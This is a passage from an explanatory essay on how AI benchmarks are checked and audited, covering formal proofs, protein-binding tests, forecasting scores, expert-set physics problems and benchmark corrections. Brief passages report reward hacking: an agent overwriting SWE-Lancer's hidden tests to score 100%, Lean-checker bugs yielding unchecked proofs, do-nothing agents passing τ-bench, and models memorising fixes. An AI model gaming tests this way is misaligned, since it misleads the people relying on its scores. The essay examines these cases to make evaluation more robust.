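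To find out why a score and an outcome differ, researchers need to record what happened in between. METR's maintainers did this by giving reasons for each rejection. If most rejected patches don't fix the problem, the benchmark's tests are flawed. If the patches work but take too long to review, the score may be right, and a company might gain more from improving its review process than from buying a better model.

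Expert judgment needs checking too, because much depends on who does the judging. Maintainers accepted 68% of human patches, and GDPval's experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. Without a human baseline, METR would have reported a gap of 35 points instead of 24. The baseline can also change. METR notes that maintainers may adopt different standards once models write and review more of their projects' code.

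Field evidence also goes out of date quickly. The biology trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared six months later. The newest model in METR's maintainer study was more than a year old by December 2026. Some findings from such studies can remain useful, such as the unreliability of developers' own estimates, but the figures don't measure current models.

The trials of developers and novices also can't show whether a model with a higher score is more useful than one with a lower score, because they compared people who had AI with people who did not. Testing that would require randomly assigning different models to similar people. The difference between two good models is likely to be small, so detecting it would take a large trial. With 246 tasks, the first METR trial measured its effect to within about 19 percentage points. Measuring a difference between two models to within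 5 points would take roughly 14 times as many tasks, or about 3,400. At two hours per task and $150 an hour, the developers' pay alone would be about $1 million.

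## Answers settled by proof, measurement or later events

METR's maintainers and GDPval's experts had to give opinions, and they often disagreed. Some tasks have results that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. A program can check a formal proof line by line, a laboratory can measure whether a protein attaches to its target, and later events show whether a forecast was right. People still have to set up each test and decide what its result means.

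### Formal proof

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. To prove a theorem in it, a person or a model writes a formal statement of the theorem and then a proof. A small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof. A proof that passes covers every case in the statement, whereas a software test covers only the cases its author thought of.

The kernel doesn't check whether the statement means the same as the original problem. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) gives an example from miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 mathematics problems in both English and Lean. The English version states that ∛r + 1/∛r = 3 and asks for a proof that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. This is true, because cubing the first equation and simplifying gives r + 1/r = 18, and doing the same again gives r³ + 1/r³ = 5778.

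The Lean version is false because Lean's library defines r^(1/3) differently from school mathematics when r is negative. It drops the minus sign, takes the cube root and halves it. If r is −143.55, Lean's r^(1/3) is about 2.618, which satisfies the condition r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3. But r³ + 1/r³ is then about −3 million instead of the expected 5778. No model can prove the Lean version, so even a model that solves the school problem gets no credit.

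Ospanov and colleagues found mismatches between the English and Lean versions of more than half of the problems. Sixteen problems were impossible to prove as written in the benchmark. In 169, the Lean version was easier than the original, and in 81 of those it was much easier. If these two groups don't overlap, they make up 38% of the benchmark. One example is a 1983 Olympiad problem, which is to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and find when equality holds. The Lean version left out the question of equality.

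Such faults can move a score in either direction. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) corrected 20 unprovable statements from several Lean benchmarks. Two models that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions. Simplified statements raise scores. The model Goedel-V2 proved 42 of miniF2F's 45 much-simplified test problems, but only 36 after Ospanov and colleagues restored the original difficulty. Its score on the whole test set fell from 82.0% to 74.2%, a net loss of 19 problems. The simplified problems account for a net loss of only ten, so other corrections or chance must explain the rest.

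Models now translate problems into Lean too, and their translations need checking. A model judge approved about 97% of translations by a system called Herald, but human experts approved only 66%. Herald had 128 attempts at each problem, which gave the judge many chances to approve a bad translation. If a judge has a 3% chance of wrongly passing each bad translation, independently of the others, it has a 98% chance of passing at least one out of 128. When translators had only one attempt, the judge was too strict, approving 58.6% of another system's translations of the test problems while the experts approved 88.1%.

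Automated checks can narrow the search for errors. A program can find a number that makes a supposed theorem false, as −143.55 does above. Models can look for differences in meaning between the English problem and its translation, but they raise many false alarms. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried this on 92 problems, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct. Even a faithful translation can be wrong if the English problem is wrong. In one problem from the ProverBench benchmark, the English version swaps two variables in the solution to an equation.

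A prover can also find an error in a problem statement by exploiting it. An AI system called Aristotle found a valid but trivial proof for a version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That version was weaker than the one he intended, and nobody had noticed the difference until Aristotle proved it.

The software around the kernel must work too. A bug in versions of Lean before 4.20 could make the software report success on a theorem the kernel had never checked. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that models in training will find any such loophole that earns them a reward.

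### Laboratory measurement

Many drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body, so designing a small protein that binds to a chosen target is useful. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence of binding to five targets. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of the proteins. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected candidates. The company Onava made and tested 322 of them and detected binding in 35, or 10.9%.

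Computer tests of protein designs are faster, but they can't replace this step. In an earlier project with the company Retro Biosciences, OpenAI wrote that such tests are often of limited value because better scores may not make a model more useful in practice. On one computer test, OpenAI's latest internal model met the design requirements 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialised model. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) notes that experiments have not yet confirmed this result.

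A binding rate is the share of tested designs in which the laboratory detected attachment to the target. It depends heavily on which targets are chosen. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists the successes for each target: 18 for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. If Onava tested about the same number of designs for each target, the rates range from 28% for IL-17A to less than 2% for TrkA. The overall rate across 322 designs was 10.9%, with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, but that margin applies only to these five targets, and the rate for a sixth could be very different.

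OpenAI's models also redesigned parts of six small antibodies, and 128 of 182 new sequences (70%) bound to their target. Because the models began with molecules that already worked, the higher rate doesn't mean that they were six times better at this task. 凤凰网 also compares the 10.9% with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion. That comparison is fair only if both experiments used equally difficult targets, similar filters and the same standard for detecting binding.

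A study by Anthropic in August 2026 shows how much a success rate can depend on which designs are counted. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview spent 24 to 48 hours on each campaign, choosing binding sites and running existing protein-design software, and submitted 30 ranked designs per target. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound (27%), but the rate among the top-ranked designs was 49%, so readers need to know which designs a figure covers. Neither rate is evidence that Claude designs proteins better than GPT-6.2, because Claude had different targets and used specialised models for more of the work.

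The laboratory has to be competent and impartial. Adaptyv, which tested designs for the Anthropic study, did not know which Claude model had produced each one. It measured binding strength at five concentrations of the target. Even a physical test can be inconclusive, and one of the 16 targets gave no interpretable measurements. The targets came from earlier public competitions and benchmarks, so the models may have seen successful designs for some of them.

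Binding is only one requirement for a drug. A protein that binds its target might also attach to other molecules, break down quickly, or bind to a spot that doesn't affect what the target does. As oaoage points out, OpenAI's designs still need tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety.

### Forecasts and later events

If a model answers a question about the future, nobody can have put the correct answer in its training data. *ForecastBench* (2024) uses this to test language models on questions about future events. A model gives the probability that an event will happen, and researchers score the forecast once the outcome is known. The usual measure is the Brier score:

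Brier score = (1/n) Σ (f_i − o_i)²

Here n is the number of questions, f_i is the forecast probability for question i, and o_i is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance to an event that happens and a 30% chance to one that doesn't. The first forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so the average is 0.065. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

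The Brier score rewards honest probabilities. If a model estimates that an event has a 70% chance and reports 70%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If it reports 90% instead, its expected score worsens to 0.25.

A single outcome reveals little about a forecaster, because events with a 30% chance often happen. Suppose 50 unrelated events each have a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster says 70% every time and another says 60%. The less accurate forecaster will still get the better Brier score about 22% of the time. With 500 events, that falls to less than 1%. A benchmark needs even more questions if many of them depend on the same election or war. *Foresight Arena* (2026), another forecasting benchmark, acknowledges that its 50 rounds give only marginal statistical power.

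Small differences between scores are therefore hard to interpret. *Foresight Arena* cites 2024 results in which superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) scored 0.096, the general public scored 0.121, and the best language model scored 0.136 without access to other people's forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described its own AI system as indistinguishable from superforecasters. The strength of such a finding depends on the number of questions, since a test with too few would also fail to separate good forecasters from average ones.

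The choice of questions also affects Brier scores, so scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. *AIA Forecaster* used one set limited to politics, economics and AI, which left out sports and weather. Near-certain questions can make every forecaster look good. If forecasters score 0.25 on ten hard questions and almost zero on 90 easy ones, their average is about 0.025, even though they did no better on the hard questions than someone who always says 50%.

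Some outcomes still need a judge. One ForecastBench question asks whether a disaster costing more than $1 billion will be "widely attributed to an AI cyberattack" before 2025. If a power grid failed and experts disagreed about the cause, someone would have to decide what "widely" means.

Hurricane forecasts have a clearer outcome, because forecasters can measure the distance between a storm's predicted and actual positions. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports these errors for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. Google DeepMind's model had smaller errors than every other publicly available model compared. It also beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% for positions five days ahead. It had beaten them at most time ranges in 2025 too, so a lucky season is a less likely explanation.

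The same model predicted storm strength only about as well as the official forecasts, and a method that combines and corrects several models did better. The comparison also left out the main European models, so it doesn't show that DeepMind's model was the best in the world.

There are few storms in a season, and forecasters predict each one many times. Twenty forecasts of one storm are weaker evidence than one forecast of each of 20 storms, because a model that gets the surrounding winds wrong can repeat the mistake in each forecast. The first Atlantic hurricane of 2026, Isaias, did not form until October, as Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, so the Atlantic results up to September covered only weaker storms. Isaias was a useful further test, though only a single storm. Conventional models first predicted that it would head for southeastern Louisiana,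 while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

Average error also doesn't measure how steady a forecast is, which matters to people planning an evacuation. Lowry writes that DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell had the smallest errors overall but at first jumped around far more than the official ones. The National Hurricane Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to avoid sudden changes that may reverse a few hours later.

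The main practical drawback of these tests is having to wait for events. A forecast of the 2028 US presidential election can't be scored until the election is over, and by then the developer may have replaced the model several times. Researchers can test a model on past events instead, but this gives weaker evidence. In August 2026, for example, the European weather centre introduced a correction that cut its AI model's errors in storm strength to a third when applied to storms from 2025. Only new storms can show whether the correction works as well on weather its developers had not seen.

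### When a model corrects the experts

Other people can check a calculation in theoretical physics by repeating it, but most calculations can't be checked with a proof checker or a quick experiment. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. The AI agents tested could write programs and, in one version of the test, search the web.

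Chandra and colleagues avoided using a model as a judge by asking for numerical answers. One problem was originally to derive a formula for how fast axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. Physicists can write the same formula in many ways, so the organisers supplied values for the particle's mass and other quantities and asked for the rate in two cases. Numbers are easy to compare, and a faulty derivation is unlikely to produce the right ones.

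With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems. It seemed at first to have failed several more, but when Chandra and colleagues went back to the specialists, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these, Astra's answer was right in each case. This is stronger evidence than several models voting against an answer key, because the specialists could find the exact step where they had gone wrong.

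Like other audits that start from disagreements, this one would miss any mistake that Astra shared with a specialist. It could also raise Astra's score but never lower it.

The test had other weaknesses. Two problems didn't fully specify their conventions, so the organisers accepted the agents' different choices. Each agent also took the test only once. GLM 5.3 solved 21 problems with web access and 26 without it, largely because a sign error early in a set of linked problems made its later answers wrong.

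### What these tests leave out

Problems in TheoPhysEval had to have answers that were simple to check but hard to guess. Chandra and colleagues found that such problems are plentiful in some fields, such as quantum field theory, and harder to construct in others. They also advised contributors to publish important results instead of submitting them, so the test contains no major open problems.

Before a physicist has a well-defined calculation to do, someone has to propose a theory, decide which questions to ask of it, and turn one of those questions into something calculable. An agent could solve all 50 problems and still be poor at these earlier steps. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, agents asked to suggest new problems focus too much on uninteresting details, and are not good at switching to a simpler problem when the first proves too hard. They couldn't measure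 either weakness, and physicists don't fully agree on what makes a problem interesting.

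## Who reviews benchmarks and who corrects them

TheoPhysEval went back to the specialists who had written the problems, and they corrected their own solutions. Many benchmark errors are found only after release, when people are already quoting the scores and the authors may have moved on to other work. Whether anyone fixes them then depends on who has access, time and a reason to look.

### What peer review lets through

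Peer review is the usual outside check on a new academic benchmark. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises reviewers to expect a clear account of what a benchmark measures, why the researchers chose it, and how reliable and valid it is. It also warns that wide use doesn't make a benchmark valid. Reviewers can check all this by reading the paper, but to find a wrong answer key or a faulty test, they would have to work through the items, which takes far longer. Companies can also release benchmarks without peer review.

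*Measuring what Matters*, published in November 2025, indicates what reviewers accept. Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out all but 522. From those, 29 experts selected 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, then answered a set of questions about each paper.

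Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark measured, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested ideas, such as harmlessness. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. About half (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The Oxford Internet Institute's press release about the review, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), states that around half of the benchmarks tested abstract ideas without clearly defining them. This claim is stronger than the review's own result, because a researcher can define a term clearly even when its definition is contested.

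The percentages are approximate because usually only one expert reviewed each paper. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But even if the true share of papers with statistical tests were double the estimate, most benchmarks at these conferences would still have passed peer review without such tests.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Developers should define the ability they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative tasks, and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, compare models with statistical methods, analyse the models' errors, and argue explicitly that the benchmark measures what they say it does. The AIME mathematics competition is an example of why representative tasks matter. It forbids calculators,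 so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a high score therefore doesn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

Bean writes in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* that one academic who reviewed the study called these recommendations "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper". If so, telling developers about good practice may not be enough, since many already know it.

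### Two checklists

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) assumed in *BetterBench* that developers build poor benchmarks because they don't know what a good one requires, so the researchers wrote a checklist, drawn from a larger set of 46 criteria. The criteria range from the involvement of subject experts to a way for users to report problems. Two of the researchers independently scored each of 24 benchmarks, giving 0, 5, 10 or 15 points per criterion, and then agreed on a final score.

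MMLU scored lowest, with an average of 5.5, while GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scored 11.0. Model developers had nevertheless reported results on both when they released GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini, without mentioning the difference in quality. For 14 of the 24 benchmarks, the benchmark developers had neither run the same model several times nor reported any statistical uncertainty. For 17, they provided no easy way to reproduce the original results.

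Unlike the quality scores researchers compute from model results, these ratings don't reward a benchmark for being difficult. But every criterion has equal weight, so giving a contact address counts as much as involving an expert. Reuel and colleagues also describe the checklist as a minimum standard and don't try to judge construct validity. A well-documented benchmark could score highly even if many answers in its key are wrong.

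*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is for benchmarks in which AI agents carry out tasks with many steps. Reviewers use it to check whether an agent needs the intended ability to complete a task, and whether a passing grade means that the agent completed it. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had faults in the tasks, seven had faults in the grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting of results.

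One of the ten, τ-bench, has agents deal with airline customers. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the grader checks that the booking records haven't changed. An agent that does nothing also leaves the records unchanged, so it passes these tasks and scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. Running a do-nothing agent takes almost no effort and would have revealed the problem before release.

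Some developers now apply the checklist to their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that a separate agent calculates the scores on hidden data, and names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its main gap. Such admissions help readers, but a developer who overlooked a shortcut while building a benchmark may overlook it again while filling in the checklist.

### Who audits, and what they gain

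After release, outsiders can audit a benchmark too. They differ in what they can see and in what they gain from finding a fault:

| Auditor | Access | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| A developer whose models take the test, such as OpenAI | Records of its own models' attempts, and money for many reviewers | An explanation for low scores, or a reason to drop the test |
| A firm with a rival benchmark, such as Datacurve | Public tasks and tests, and its own trial runs | Attention and customers for its own benchmark |
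| Academics, such as the group behind the Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Public tasks and code | Publications, and influence on later benchmarks |
| An independent evaluator, such as Epoch AI | Records of its own test runs, and all the questions in benchmarks it owns | A reputation for careful measurement |
| A volunteer, such as Gabor or Kim | Public tasks, and any models they can afford | Readers, or a better benchmark for their own research |

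These interests can affect where an auditor looks. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from tasks that its own model o3 often failed, so any unfair test it found helped explain o3's failures. The faults can still be real, and anyone can check the published examples against the public tasks.

OpenAI also published findings that were awkward for itself. It reported that GPT-5.2 had memorised some of the fixes, and it publicly retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro five months after making it.

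Datacurve chose tasks at random when it compared SWE-bench Pro with its own DeepSWE, so it could not pick only Pro's worst tasks. Other claims it made for DeepSWE had weaker support. For example, it runs every model with the same simple software and claimed that this software "matches or beats" the tools that developers provide for their own models. Kim points out that the claim rested on ten tasks, with one run for each combination and no margin of error.

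Academics can find serious faults if a benchmark's files are public. In SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark from OpenAI, the tests were in a password-protected archive. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite them without the password and score 100% without solving any tasks. Some academic audits also involve companies. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, several of whom work at the company Together AI, present a tool that uses agents to audit individual tasks.

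Volunteers may check benchmarks because they need one that works. Gabor, for example, repeatedly found wrong or inadequate tests in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, while using it in an earlier project.

Even an independent evaluator can have ties to the companies it evaluates. Epoch AI gets most of its funding for benchmarking from philanthropic grants and donations, but it also does commissioned work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, which describes a set of very hard mathematics problems, states that OpenAI supports the project.

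Epoch AI also shows that an auditor with no model to promote can be too generous. It once called the error rate in SWE-bench Verified "relatively low" and estimated it at 5% to 10%. OpenAI later audited only some of the tasks and found serious flaws in enough of them to make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The two may have counted different things as errors, but if OpenAI's count is right, Epoch underestimated the problem.

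### Corrections, warnings and retractions

Auditors can't change the official version of a benchmark they don't own. They can publish a corrected copy, as the MMLU-Redux reviewers did, but developers may keep reporting scores on the original. Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong, who study benchmark errors, therefore hope to work with benchmark organisations to correct or remove flawed benchmarks, according to Stanford University (2025).

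A benchmark can also break when nobody has changed it. OSWorld, a test of computer use, includes tasks on live websites. When Zhu, Jin and colleagues examined its 46 Chrome browser tasks, changes to the websites had broken 13 of the tasks. This made the leading open-source agent's score on the 46 tasks 28 percentage points too low. No review before release could have caught this, so someone has to keep checking the benchmark after release.

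On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned readers that an AI-assisted review of FrontierMath had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were right. It promised to publish new scores after people had checked the problems thoroughly. On 12 June it released a second version, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

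The original FrontierMath benchmark had 350 problems, according to systems-analysis.ru, so the changes in version 2 affected 42% of them. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar. Epoch kept the first version available, which helps readers interpret older results. FrontierMath scores are now ambiguous without a version number because the two versions contain different problems.

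An evaluator can attach a warning to a benchmark it doesn't own. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page has the label "Flawed" beside the benchmark's name but still shows the scores. The label doesn't indicate how serious the flaws are, and the text below it still gives the old estimate of 5% to 10%. Epoch also continued to maintain its version of the test, releasing an update on 6 March 2026, 11 days after OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on the benchmark.

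Evaluators sometimes make smaller corrections by leaving out tasks that don't run properly on their computers. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Scores on the same benchmark can therefore cover different tasks. Epoch calculates that its omissions could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and expects the real effect to be much smaller.

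OpenAI's retraction of its advice on SWE-bench Pro had a limited effect because old announcements still include the scores, and other people can keep using a benchmark after its best-known supporter abandons it. For example, EvalBuilder used SWE-bench Verified as a reference benchmark in experiments that included GPT-5.5. OpenAI released that model about two months after it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

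A flawed benchmark can still be worth using, because its old scores allow comparisons with earlier models and researchers who study faulty tests need examples. But a score misleads readers when it circulates without a warning that the benchmark is flawed.

### No leaderboard without an audit trail

In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed a rule to keep scores and warnings together: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The audit trail would accompany the score wherever it appeared, and would include:

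- how people reviewed the benchmark and which tasks they removed
- any details that the tests require but the task descriptions leave out
- what the developers did to limit contamination
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

The second score can separate models that look equal. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken and two models both score 80%. Model A solves 93% of the sound tasks and passes 50% of the broken ones, while model B solves 85% of the sound tasks and passes 68% of the broken ones. B's higher pass rate on the broken tasks might mean it has memorised or copied the official fixes.

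Ganhotra wants the same rule to apply to companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It didn't disclose the tasks or how anyone had checked them, so outsiders can't tell what the 4.6-point improvement means. Such numbers can influence purchases. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

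A rule that benchmark scores must have an audit trail works only if someone enforces it. Leaderboard operators could refuse to list scores without one, and journals could refuse to publish them. Reuel and colleagues suggest stronger ways to standardise how benchmark results are reported, including legal requirements and conditions in government contracts.

### Paying for audits without leaking the test

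A thorough audit is expensive. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks that OpenAI's filter had flagged in SWE-bench Pro, which makes 1,430 reviews. If each took two hours, about the pace of the engineers who later repaired the benchmark, the total would be almost 2,900 hours. A university group could rarely afford that much engineering time. AI can do more of the searching, and OpenAI writes that better models have made flaws easier to find, but people still have to check what the models flag.

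Reviewing a random sample takes less work than reviewing every task, and Zhu, Jin and colleagues recommend sampling when developers lack the resources to measure flaws in full. Suppose auditors review 100 of Pro's 731 tasks and find that 30 are broken. The share for the whole benchmark is then probably between 22% and 38%. That estimate is precise enough for a warning, but a repair would also require finding the broken tasks among the other 631, of which there would be about 190.

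Publishing an audit can also leak the test. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI printed the description of the pylint task along with the function name that the hidden test requires. A model trained on that page could use the name to pass. The extra harm is small here because the benchmark was already public, but the owner of a private benchmark would have to replace any task an auditor revealed. An auditor could publish details of a small sample of tasks, which the owner would then retire, and give only totals for the rest.

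Keeping the test set private limits leaks but makes outside checks harder. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that such tests depend on their owners' continued goodwill. Epoch AI lets outsiders read models' attempts on only ten public FrontierMath questions. Epoch found the errors in the other problems itself, but more than a year after completing the main set. The questions are also not fully private, because testing a model that runs on its developer's computers means sending them there.

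An outside auditor could instead read the private items under a confidentiality agreement, then publish the error rate and corrected scores but not the items. This would suit FrontierCode, whose tasks Cognition keeps private. The auditor should choose which items to sample, and the owner should be able to remove test content from the report but not block the findings.

Readers would still depend on the auditor's standards, which can differ even between two reviews of the same tasks, as they did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro. A second auditor with the same access could judge part of the sample independently, and the published report could include how often the two agreed.
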